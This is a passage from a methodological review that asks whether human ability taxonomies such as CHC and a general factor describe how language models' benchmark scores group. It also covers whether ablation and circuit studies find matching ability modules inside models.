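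Removing the effect of size or date also removes real differences in ability, however, because larger models know more and newer ones are better. The quantization account even leads us to expect a general factor that follows size. With this overall progress removed, we can see what else the tests have in common, which is more useful for someone who wants a list of distinct abilities.

### A test with hypotheses fixed in advance

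Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything distinct. He took a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It included 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of his benchmarks, a configuration being a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four benchmarks imitated paid or practical work, such as handling bank customers' requests. The rest tested things like science, coding and following instructions. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the data:

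| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variation shared by the tests | 74.5% | Supported |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Supported |
| Removing the date trend weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| The economic tests form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | Only one factor kept | Failed |
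| Several factors predict economic scores better than one overall average | The gain is clearly above zero, and most of the four tests improve | Squared error falls by .037 | Supported |

Missing the 15-point threshold by a tenth of a point means little, because the uncertainty ranged from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With one entry per base model, the fall was 24 points. Zhu also discloses that he chose the threshold after misreading Kearns's results and kept it anyway.

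The other failure is weaker evidence than it seems about whether the economic tests are distinct. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the rest. To pass parallel analysis, the second had to exceed 1.57, about 64 per cent of that remainder, but it reached 0.91. A rule based on fit selected four factors. When Zhu extracted three factors after removing the date trend, all four economic tests loaded most heavily on the same one, but so did a difficult coding test and a test of general knowledge.

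For the prediction test, he hid one benchmark at a time and summarised the other eleven either as a plain average or as three factor scores. To prevent leakage, he recomputed the factors each time without the models whose scores he was predicting. The average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors for 81 per cent. The gain was similar when he counted each base model only once, and it grew when he used four or five factors.

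The improvement came from linear methods. Two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average, though they were less accurate to begin with. The eight other benchmarks gained at least as much as the economic ones on average (.048), so the extra information wasn't specifically economic. The hidden benchmark often closely resembled one of the other eleven, such as another test of command-line work. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once.

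These results are compatible, because parallel analysis tests for another large dimension, while several small ones can improve prediction. The better prediction shows that a single score loses information, which is a reason to report more than an average. But it gives little reason to report these particular factors, because three numbers can carry more information than one without each measuring an ability, and any rotation of the three factors carries the same information.

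### Whether the general dimension is breaking up

Krakauer suggests that the general dimension strengthened while every company was building larger models by the same recipe, and weakened once they began to specialise. He compared models released in successive periods on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
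|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | .43 | 64% |

The last row is weak evidence. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still capture roughly 60 per cent of the variation on average, because there are so few models. Krakauer calls the finding descriptive and notes that parallel analysis is impossible with so little data. When he added the models one by one in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90 per cent, but the large differences between old and new models may hide a recent change.

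The earlier fall is more believable, since it also appeared on five benchmarks, from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period. Specialisation could explain it, but so could saturation, because the newer models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks. In Zhu's larger sample, from well after reasoning models became common, the first component still accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. Mixing release dates inflates that figure, but the sample gives little sign that a general dimension is breaking down.

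Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the first component is removed, and he interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But removing the component produces this pattern by itself. When all the tests have nearly equal weight in the first component, removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, the remaining correlations must average about −.25, and he found −.24. The differences among these correlations may still be informative, since competition mathematics correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

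### How stable the dimensions are

A usable taxonomy should reappear when researchers test other models or choose other benchmarks. Within a single dataset, the dimensions can be quite stable. When Maimon and colleagues left out a random 30 per cent of their models, the eight factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one benchmark rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. They could also estimate a new model's scores on all 44 benchmarks by running it on twelve. When they tested this on twenty held-out models, the estimates were poor by their criterion for only one.

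The factors are much less consistent across datasets. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and, later, Maimon and colleagues used several of the same tests. In Burnell's study, the test of social bias shared a factor with two mathematics tests, with loadings of 1.01, .96 and .86 (a loading can exceed 1 when factors are correlated). In Maimon's, it loaded .73 on the entailment factor and slightly negatively on the factor that contained the mathematics tests. The tests of film-review sentiment and news summarization shared the comprehension factor in Burnell's study but were on separate factors in Maimon's. Some separation is expected because Maimon's study had eight factors and Burnell's had three, but the bias test's shift from a high loading alongside the mathematics tests to a slightly negative one goes beyond that.

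The choice of benchmarks affects even the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models figure matrices as images, and the models' scores barely correlated (.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but if leaderboards consisted mostly of visual puzzles, the leading dimension might look very different.

Only the first dimension reappears in nearly every study, and it doesn't help as a taxonomy because a single dimension can't separate ability in law from ability in programming. It also isn't obviously the best summary of a model's quality. Maimon and colleagues could compare 13 models with people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. The average of the eight skills correlated with the votes at .73, while a plain average of the benchmark scores correlated with them at about .86.

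For now, the smaller dimensions seem to describe only the particular models and tests used to compute them. Larger samples of independently trained models might make the dimensions more stable, but developers change their methods so often that the population of models may change too quickly for this to work.

The objections to factors in people also apply to these dimensions, which needn't correspond to anything inside a model and leave out whatever every model does equally well. Predicting ordinary English text was one of the three dimensions in 2023. Zhu's twelve benchmarks don't measure this ability separately, and no factor represents it, though every model on the leaderboard still depends on it.

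## Whether models' scores group the way human scores do

Maimon and colleagues extracted factors from models' scores and named them afterwards. Researchers can also start by sorting the tests under headings from human taxonomies, then check whether models' scores group the same way. If the headings describe how models differ, two tests under the same heading should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests under other headings. A general factor is not evidence for the headings, because it reflects correlations among all the tests, whichever heading they are under.

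So far, models' scores have shown a general factor like the one in human scores, but little sign of the narrower groupings found beneath it in human scores. However, the studies have weaknesses, and none tested fairly for those groupings.

### Four CHC abilities in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested four CHC abilities directly. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, then removed near-copies in three increasingly strict ways. The strictest dropped models with almost the same name and the same number of parameters as another, which left 591. The results were much the same with the larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415. Names don't reliably show which base model a developer started from, so some of the remaining models probably shared one.

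They sorted twelve tests under four headings before looking at how the scores correlated. The last two columns are averages worked out from their table of correlations:

| CHC ability | Tests | Correlation with each other | Correlation with the other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation of a scene), school word problems, elementary mathematics | .55 | .68 |
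| Quantitative knowledge | Three other sets of mathematics questions | .67 | .64 |
| Reading and writing | European history, US history, WinoGrande (fill a gap in an ambiguous sentence) | .91 | .76 |
| Domain-specific knowledge | Law and ethics, health, miscellaneous facts | .98 | .79 |

All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of .73, compared with .45 to .50 in people. But the fluid reasoning tests correlated less with one another than with the other tests. HellaSwag, classed as a fluid reasoning test, correlated at .95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, but at only .45 with elementary mathematics, another fluid reasoning test. Some of the mathematics tests were short and so less reliable, but even after correcting for that, the fluid reasoning tests would correlate at about .61 with one another and .81 with the knowledge tests.

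Ilić and Gignac first tried to fit the CHC hierarchy, with a general factor above the four abilities. This model divides the variance in each ability into a part due to the general factor and a remainder specific to that ability. An ability that loads .9 on the general factor has a remainder of 1 − .81, or .19, but a best-fitting loading of 1.05 would give a remainder of −.10, which is impossible because variance can't be negative. Two of the four abilities had negative remainders. This often happens when the data can't distinguish an ability from the general factor, or when the tests assigned to one ability don't belong together.

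Ilić and Gignac then looked for a structure that did fit. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model scored only .81 on a fit index where they wanted at least .95, and a two-factor model scored .87. They settled on a general factor behind all twelve tests and an extra factor behind the six reading and knowledge tests. They also allowed three pairs of similar tests, such as the two history tests, to correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model scored .98. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, against 40 to 50 per cent in people, and the extra factor's loadings averaged .50. Because they arrived at this structure after seeing the data, its good fit is only weak evidence for it.

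The merging of reading with knowledge is close to the human pattern. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at .91. The failure of fluid reasoning is a bigger problem for CHC, but they call their tests of it "at best, acceptable". Two of the three were mathematics tests, and none used figure matrices. They also had no human scores on the twelve tests, so we don't know whether people's scores would have fitted the four headings any better. The result is clearer evidence against this way of sorting benchmarks than against the human taxonomy.

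The mix of models may also have hidden finer groupings in the scores. On the history and knowledge tests, the scores had a kurtosis (a measure of a distribution's shape) of about −1.5 to −1.6, which is between the −1.2 of evenly spread scores and the −2 of two equal clumps. This suggests that many models could answer such questions either fairly well or hardly at all. A split like that pushes correlations between tests towards 1, whatever their subjects.

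Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability". They avoid "artificial general intelligence" partly because none of the tests was spatial. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier in 2024 that an intelligence test must be new to the test-taker, and that models' success might be closer to expertise gained in training. A student who has practised hundreds of similar word problems may get the same mark as one who works them out from scratch, and correlations between marks can't be used to distinguish the two. Model size, a common cause of scores on different tests, correlated with the general factor at .54, which is consistent with either interpretation.

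### Thirteen laboratory tasks and random groupings

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, used tasks from experimental psychology instead of AI benchmarks. They gave text versions of thirteen tasks to 54 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from 23 families, and sorted the tasks into five groups by the research tradition they came from:

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeat digits; spot a letter that matches the one two or three places back; check sums and then recall letters |
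| Cognitive control | Name a colour label and ignore a conflicting word; find the middle arrow among others; respond to one colour only |
| Episodic memory | Recall a word list; tell studied words from similar ones; say who gave some information in a story |
| Social reasoning | Predict where somebody with a false belief will look; follow beliefs about beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rate confidence in an answer; bet on an answer |

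These groups aren't CHC abilities, though working memory is close to one. The study therefore tests human categories in general more than it tests the CHC taxonomy.

The simplest measure of grouping is the average correlation between tasks in the same group minus the average correlation between tasks in different groups. Across all thirteen tasks, this difference was −.021 in the models, with a 95 per cent interval from −.085 to .066. On average, tasks in the same group, such as two working memory tasks, were thus no more strongly correlated than tasks in different groups, such as a working memory task and a social one.

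Hou and colleagues also tested whether the task groups improve prediction. They left out one family of models at a time and used the others to learn how to predict each task score. The basic prediction used one overall dimension computed from the other twelve tasks. The extended prediction added a model's performance on the remaining tasks in the same group, after removing what the overall dimension already explained. If working memory were a real dimension of difference between models, adding a model's score for repeating digits should predict its letter-matching score better than its overall level alone.

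The extra information lowered the prediction error by 3.02 per cent, with an interval from −5.85 to 6.01 per cent. To judge whether that was any better than chance, they tried every other way of dividing thirteen tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two. The number of such divisions is

13! / (3! × 3! × 3! × 2! × 2! × 3! × 2!) = 600,600

The first five terms in the denominator correct for the order of tasks within groups, and the last two correct for the order of groups of equal size. About 88,000 of these divisions (14.62 per cent) did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

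A null result like this could mean that models lack the human groups or that the test was too weak to find them. Hou and colleagues checked by simulating 100 sets of model scores in which the groups were about as strong as in their main human sample. In 97 of the 100, no more than 5 per cent of random groupings matched the real one. The interval for the prediction gain excluded zero in only 26. The actual interval included zero, but this is close to uninformative because it usually would have even if the models had groups that strong. The 14.62 per cent of random groupings that matched the real one is much better evidence that the models' scores lacked groups of that strength. As Hou and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the psychologists' groups are as arbitrary as random ones. They designed the simulation after seeing the main results.

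### The human comparison

The strength of the human groups in that simulation came from a sample of 345 people who had done five of the tasks, two on working memory and three on cognitive control. These people's grouping contrast was .158, against −.022 for the models on the same five tasks. The interval for the difference of .180 runs from −.102 to .371, so the comparison doesn't settle whether people and models differ. Scores for repeating digits and matching letters correlated at .317 in people and .076 in models. Random error can hardly explain the low correlation in models, because their scores on these tasks were very consistent.

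A second sample of 409 people had done three tasks, two of episodic memory and one of working memory. The result depended on how the researchers scored the task of telling studied words from similar ones. With one scoring rule, the human contrast exceeded the models' by .493, and the interval excluded zero. With another, the interval included zero. With the original study's rule, the human contrast was again higher, but both contrasts were negative, so even the people's scores didn't group by heading.

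The human pattern that the models failed to match was fairly weak, perhaps because experimenters design such tasks to produce the same effect in nearly everyone, which leaves little variation between people.

### What changed when the tasks became text

No people took the text versions of the tests, so any difference between people and models may come from adapting the tests to text. In the letter-matching and word-list tasks, the models could still read the material that people had to remember. After the first presentation of the word list, people recalled 7.2 of the 16 words and the models gave 13.5. People then improved by about a word and a half with each repetition, while the models got slightly worse. There is no particular reason to expect the models' word-list scores to correlate with their scores on other memory tests.

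*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) leaves open whether models' odd results on human personality and risk questionnaires come from the questionnaires or the models. Hou and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own findings, which concern these thirteen adaptations and can't show that models lack working memory or any other ability.

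Many of the models also did the tasks badly. On the letter-matching task, 32 models beat chance by the researchers' criterion, but only three got at least 80 per cent right when matches and non-matches counted equally, all of which reason at length before answering. In the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, usually because they favoured one label. Scores like these measure whether a model can follow an unusual instruction at least as much as any mental ability. Only nine of the models that answered directly had 27 billion parameters or more, and the study included no closed models, so its results may not hold for the strongest systems.

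One dimension accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the models' scores and was closely correlated with model size (.80). A weaker second dimension changed a good deal when the researchers resampled the model families. They also grouped the tasks by the form of the answer, such as a sequence of items or a confidence rating, and got a gain of 4.63 per cent, slightly more than with the psychologists' groups. The interval for this gain also included zero, so the battery supports grouping by answer format no better than it supports the psychologists' grouping.

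### Comparing people and models question by question

Unlike Ilić and Gignac's study, others include human answers to the same questions the models answered. These studies can show whether questions that form a single scale for people also form one for models, but not which abilities go together across models.

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in twelve configurations, on the January 2026 examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Questions that more candidates answered correctly also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of .40. The researchers then simulated the correlation they would expect if the models differed from people only in having more of a single ability. The simulated correlation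 was .63, and the actual one was well below the expected range.

Something besides a shared scale must therefore affect which questions are hard. Images may be one factor, since the models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on questions with an image as on questions without one, even when they could see the image. But all twelve configurations got the same 81 per cent of the questions right, so the comparison depends mostly on the remaining fifth.

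In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared six chatbots with 931 students on a 22-question chemistry test. They tested measurement invariance one question at a time, by asking whether a student and a chatbot with the same score on the other questions were equally likely to answer it correctly. Their more flexible method flagged ten questions, four that favoured the chatbots and six that favoured the students. On one of these, 48 per cent of the students' answers and 98 per cent of the chatbots' answers were correct. On another, the figures were 66 and 24 per cent.

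The students and chatbots had similar overall scores, but their success rates across the 22 questions were practically uncorrelated (about −.07, calculated from the published figures). A score of 70 per cent on this test evidently means different things for a student and a chatbot. It is hard to say how far this generalises, because the chatbot sample consisted of twenty runs of each of six systems, and each system had to answer the whole test from one attached file. A chatbot that misread a diagram could repeat the mistake across runs.

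Neither result rules out using human categories for models. For example, a chemistry question can be unexpectedly hard for a model because it contains a drawing, but chemistry could still be a sensible category for questions without drawings.

### Reddy's claim that CHC and language models are incompatible

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes much further and argues that applying CHC to language models is a category error, like judging the athleticism of a river by its speed. Reddy gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions in four CHC areas and scored every answer twice. The first method required an exact match with the expected answer. In the second, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. Reddy takes the disagreement between the two as evidence of incompatibility:

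| Area | Average by exact match | Average by judge | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | .42 | .59 | .69 |
| Crystallised knowledge | 1.00 | .37 | Undefined |
| Quantitative reasoning | .26 | .71 | .36 |
| Reading and writing | .10 | .50 | .33 |

The paper contradicts itself about the most important row. Reddy writes in the abstract that exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions approached zero, but also writes, both there and in the results, that every model scored 100 per cent. Reddy's example fits the first version. Asked for the capital of France, a model replied that it was Paris and added some history. The judge gave the answer full marks, but it scored zero by exact match because the expected answer was the single word "Paris".

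If the near-zero scores are correct, the scoring method explains them. The model in the example knew the answer but put it in a sentence, as developers train chatbots to do. A person who replied in a full sentence would also score zero under this rule, but no examiner would conclude that people lack crystallised knowledge. Asking for a one-word answer, or accepting any reply that named Paris, would remove the problem. The scoring method probably also explains much of the gap in mathematics and in reading and writing.

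If the perfect scores are correct, there must be an error somewhere else, because an answer identical to the expected one contains the right idea and a competent judge couldn't mark it lower. Reddy instead calculates that the probability of eight models all getting perfect marks by chance is about 10⁻¹²⁰, and treats this as a refutation of the whole framework. But the calculation assumes that models answer each question by tossing a coin. If the models all know an answer, such as the capital of France, it isn't improbable that they all get the question right.

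The knowledge questions also lower the headline correlation between the two methods, which is only .175 across all 1,800 answers. Assuming each area had the same number of questions, the averages, spreads and correlations in Reddy's table give exactly .175 with the knowledge questions and about .47 without them. Most of the "catastrophic" disconnect therefore comes from the knowledge questions, the one area where the scoring appears to have gone wrong.

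None of this bears on how abilities group in models. Reddy doesn't report whether models that did well in one area also did well in another, and didn't give the questions to people. Reddy also didn't run a factor analysis, which would have meant little with only eight models. Reddy suggests that a general factor in models would come from correlations in the training data, the architecture, sensitivity to wording and the way models split up text, and would share nothing with the human one. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Reddy presents it as a theorem without measuring any of these four causes.

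### What a decisive test would need

In a decisive study, several hundred people would first take exactly the same version of the tests as the models. Researchers would go on to test the models only if the human scores fell into the expected groups. Without this check, if the groups don't appear in the models' scores, researchers can't tell whether the models or the tests are responsible. Ilić and Gignac couldn't do this check, and Hou and colleagues could do it only with different versions of some of the tasks.

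Each heading would also need several tests from different sources, to separate a skill from the effects of a single benchmark. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from six benchmarks. Questions from one benchmark of school word problems load most strongly on the first factor, labeled quantitative reasoning. Questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, load most strongly on the third, labeled misconception resistance. Either factor could reflect a skill, or only the style of one benchmark and how much developers had trained on it. If reasoning and knowledge each had a multiple-choice test, a short-answer test and a longer practical task, researchers could see whether scores grouped by heading or by format.

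They would need a fair measure of similarity, too. A common way to compare a factor in two populations is the congruence coefficient. If a test's loading is a in people and b in models, the coefficient is

φ = Σ ab / √(Σ a² × Σ b²)

where the sums run over all the tests. It equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. But it can be high even when the groups are different, because most loadings on ability tests are positive. Suppose four tests load .8, .7, .2 and .3 on a factor in people, and .3, .2, .8 and .7 in models. The factor goes with the first two tests in people and the last two in models, yet the coefficient is .60.

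*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found this problem when it compared people's and language models' answers to workplace surveys. On a survey of engagement at work, the average congruence was .86, which looks excellent, but random rearrangements gave .76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On a survey of work performance, the average was .83 and chance gave only .37, so the agreement was much stronger evidence of similarity. The surveys measured attitudes and behaviour, not ability, but a study of ability tests would need the same comparison with chance.

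The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. The models' scores would have to span a wide range without clustering near the top, as they did in the Spanish examinations, or splitting according to whether a model can follow the instructions. Researchers would need to allow for model size and release date, and to make predictions for whole model families left out of the analysis, as Hou and colleagues did. They should also fix the rival groupings in advance. Categories taken from human taxonomies would have to do better than random ones, and preferably better than a grouping by answer format or serial depth, since any sensible classification might beat chance.

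Finally, the test would have to be sensitive enough for either result to be informative. In Hou and colleagues' simulation, the interval for the prediction gain failed to detect groups as strong as those in human scores about three times out of four. More tasks would help, but it is harder to increase the number of independently trained models.

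## Whether human ability categories appear inside a model

Correlations between models' scores can't show whether human ability categories match parts of the mechanism, so researchers look for matching parts by damaging a network and testing what it can still do. Neurologists learn from strokes similarly, but they can't choose or undo the damage.

### What ablation can show

Researchers can disable parts of a model as small as a single weight (parameter) or neuron. They can also disable larger parts, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Disabling a part, called ablation, usually means setting its output to zero or replacing it with its output on some other input.

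Suppose disabling some neurons lowers a model's arithmetic score from 80 to 40 per cent but its grammar score only from 95 to 93. Those neurons may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile than grammar, so that any damage would hurt it more. Finding other neurons whose removal hurts grammar but not arithmetic would rule out the second explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

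Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a textbook case from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model:

| Parts disabled | Change in factual recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those most active in recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those most active in reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

The random control matters because removing any part of a network reduces its capacity. But the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 points is four or five questions.

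Even a clear double dissociation can mislead. Zeroing a neuron may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that scores can then fall even if the neuron had no role in the task. Two tasks can also dissociate because of a few components they don't share, even if they share most of the others.

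If a human ability category applies inside a model, disabling the parts that one task uses should harm other tasks in that category and spare tasks in different ones. A double dissociation between two tasks is not enough to establish a category. Addition and multiplication might also dissociate, but arithmetic would still be a sensible category.

### Benchmark Profiling

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used ablation with abilities taken explicitly from CHC. They chose ten and gave each a place in the taxonomy:

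| Ability | Place in CHC | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Light is to dark as truth is to what? |
| Inductive reasoning | Fluid reasoning | What comes after A, C, E, G? |
| Deductive reasoning | Fluid reasoning | What follows from these premises about a cat? |
| Temporal reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Which event came first? |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | Fluid reasoning, with everyday knowledge | What happened to the ice cream left in the sun? |
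| Quantitative reasoning | Quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning | Solve a word problem with one irrelevant number |
| Contextual recall | Short-term memory | Which river does the passage link to Rome? |
| Long-term knowledge | Long-term storage and retrieval | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Semantic relationships | Comprehension-knowledge | What is Alice's role in relation to Charlie? |
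| Spatial reasoning | Visual processing | Which object is directly below the circle? |

Some of these placements are doubtful. Knowing a capital city would normally count as comprehension-knowledge, and the question about rivers hardly tests memory, since the passage stays in view.

In the first of the procedure's four steps, an OpenAI model wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers, mostly postgraduates, looked at a sample and picked the intended ability 92 per cent of the time, though only 74 per cent for the worst of the ten.

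Second, the researchers estimated how much each weight matters to each set of questions. If θ is the weight and L is the model's loss on the questions, then

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

Multiplying the gradient ∂L/∂θ by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has an importance of 0.01.

Third, they set the most important 1.024 per cent of the feed-forward weights to zero, which gave ten damaged copies of the model, one per ability. Finally, they ran the copies on ten ordinary benchmarks and calculated

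impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance)

If a model falls from 80 to 75 per cent on questions with four options, the impact is 5/55, or about .09. A benchmark's profile is its list of ten impacts. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model:

| Benchmark | Impact of the ability its name suggests | Largest impact |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Quantitative, .060 | Long-term knowledge, .091 |
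| LogiQA | Deductive, .019 | Commonsense and temporal, both .033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense, .026 | Inductive, .064 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive, .068 | Quantitative, .069 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on mixtures of abilities that their names don't indicate. That may be true, and ADeLe's ratings of questions support it. But the weights labelled "commonsense" may equally have little to do with commonsense, in which case their low impact on CommonsenseQA isn't evidence about the benchmark. The profiles alone can't show which explanation is right.

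The controls don't settle the question either. Besides the volunteers' labels, the main check compared damage to feed-forward weights with damage to weights of every kind. Removing the contextual recall weights lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77 to 74 per cent when only feed-forward weights were removed, and to 10 per cent when weights of every kind were, with the model producing repetitive nonsense. This justifies leaving attention alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if one per cent of the feed-forward weights were removed at random. On the programming benchmark MBPP, removing the weights for any one of the ten abilities had an impact of between .09 and .13. Kim and colleagues infer that programming needs nearly every ability, but general damage to the model would produce much the same pattern.

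The published scores are also inconsistent with the published accuracies. Removing the contextual recall weights lowered accuracy from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent on a benchmark of factual questions where chance accuracy is zero. The formula gives an impact of .33, but the table of profiles lists .088.

Profiles from three models had an average similarity of .64, on a scale where identical profiles score 1. Kim and colleagues interpret this as broad agreement, but by the formula they give, the similarity between two lists of ten random numbers would average about .75 or higher.

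Kim and colleagues argue that some overlap between the abilities is natural because CHC abilities correlate in people, but they don't report how many weights two abilities share. The profiles do suggest that the sets of weights aren't identical. Removing the semantic weights hurt performance on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, much more than removing the deductive weights did (.328 against .047), while on Logical Deduction, removing the deductive weights hurt slightly more (.068 against .045).

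Most importantly, the method would return ten sets of weights for any ten sets of questions, including questions about cooking, football or the weather, because it selects the most important one per cent of weights for each set. Finding weights for deductive reasoning is therefore no evidence that deductive reasoning is a distinct unit inside the model. The method also can't discover abilities outside the ten it was given. A fairer test would compare the CHC headings with other ways of dividing the same questions, as Hou and colleagues did with scores.

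### Four domains from brain research

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that human ability categories appear inside a model, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each model did about equally well in all four domains, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

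The researchers paired every question with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two versions by a gradient. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to getting the answer right. They kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

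They then disabled each task's neurons by setting their activity to its value on the near-copy, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. Setting the activity to zero gave similar results.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Average drop on other tasks in that domain | Average drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
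| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The damage spreads within a domain but mostly not beyond it, as we would expect if the domain were a real category. An algorithm that sorted the tasks by neuron overlap alone produced groups that closely matched the four domains (.78 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance), so the domains were not simply built into the result. However, people chose the 46 tasks, and a different selection might have produced different groups.

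These human categories differ from the CHC ones. *A Definition of AGI* treats mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning as separate domains, while Han and colleagues group arithmetic with logic. It also classes a question about dropping a glass bottle as general knowledge, but in their scheme it would be physical reasoning. Han and colleagues took their domains mostly from brain imaging, which studies what happens inside people, rather than from correlations between people's scores.

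### Why the size of the parts matters

Hanna and colleagues had earlier found much weaker evidence for one of these boundaries. They compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

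Across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, circuits for two grammar tasks had a median overlap of .15, hardly more than the .11 for a grammar task and a reasoning task. No single region handled grammar. The researchers also tested how well one task's circuit could do another task on its own, where 1 means as well as the whole model. The median was .11 between grammar tasks and .14 between reasoning tasks, but only .01 or .05 between a grammar task and a reasoning task, depending on which one the circuit came from. This second result favours the human distinction between grammar and reasoning, although a circuit for one grammar task usually did another one badly.

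Part of the explanation may be that a model's large components serve many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six tasks on five small models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, disabling a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task only 0.7 points more than disabling other tasks' circuits, or 5.4 points more with a second circuit-finding method. The circuits shared most of their feed-forward blocks, even when the tasks had nothing in common.

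Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but varied from question to question. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's questions made up about 4 per cent of a typical question's circuit, while larger parts that recurred that often made up 89 per cent. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. With the larger parts, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (.23) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (.56).

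In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found no match between human ability categories and groups of larger modules in early Llama models. Extra training restricted to the modules linked to a skill had no clear advantage over the same amount of training in random modules.

Individual neurons may be the wrong unit for finding separate abilities. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied networks trained on simple laboratory tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In one type of network, no division of the neurons produced a clear double dissociation between two of these tasks, but a search for combinations of neurons did. So a failure to find separate neurons doesn't prove that two abilities share a mechanism. But such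 a search starts from two functions that somebody has already named, and more freedom to combine neurons makes it easier to find a split between them. Saha and colleagues report control experiments to address this concern.

### Attention heads with human job titles

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that specialise in one of eight functions, including retrieval (finding information in the text supplied), knowledge recall, mathematical calculation and logical reasoning. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one function, and trained a classifier to tell from the heads' activity which function a model was using. They then suppressed the heads that contributed most to the classifier's predictions.

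In six models, this usually did far more damage than suppressing the same number of random heads. For two functions, Ma and colleagues also swapped the heads. The figures are the percentages of answers that stayed close to the model's original ones:

| Model and heads suppressed | Retrieval | Knowledge recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 85 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval heads | 8 | 33 |
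| Llama-3.1-8B, recall heads | 75 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 75 | 54 |
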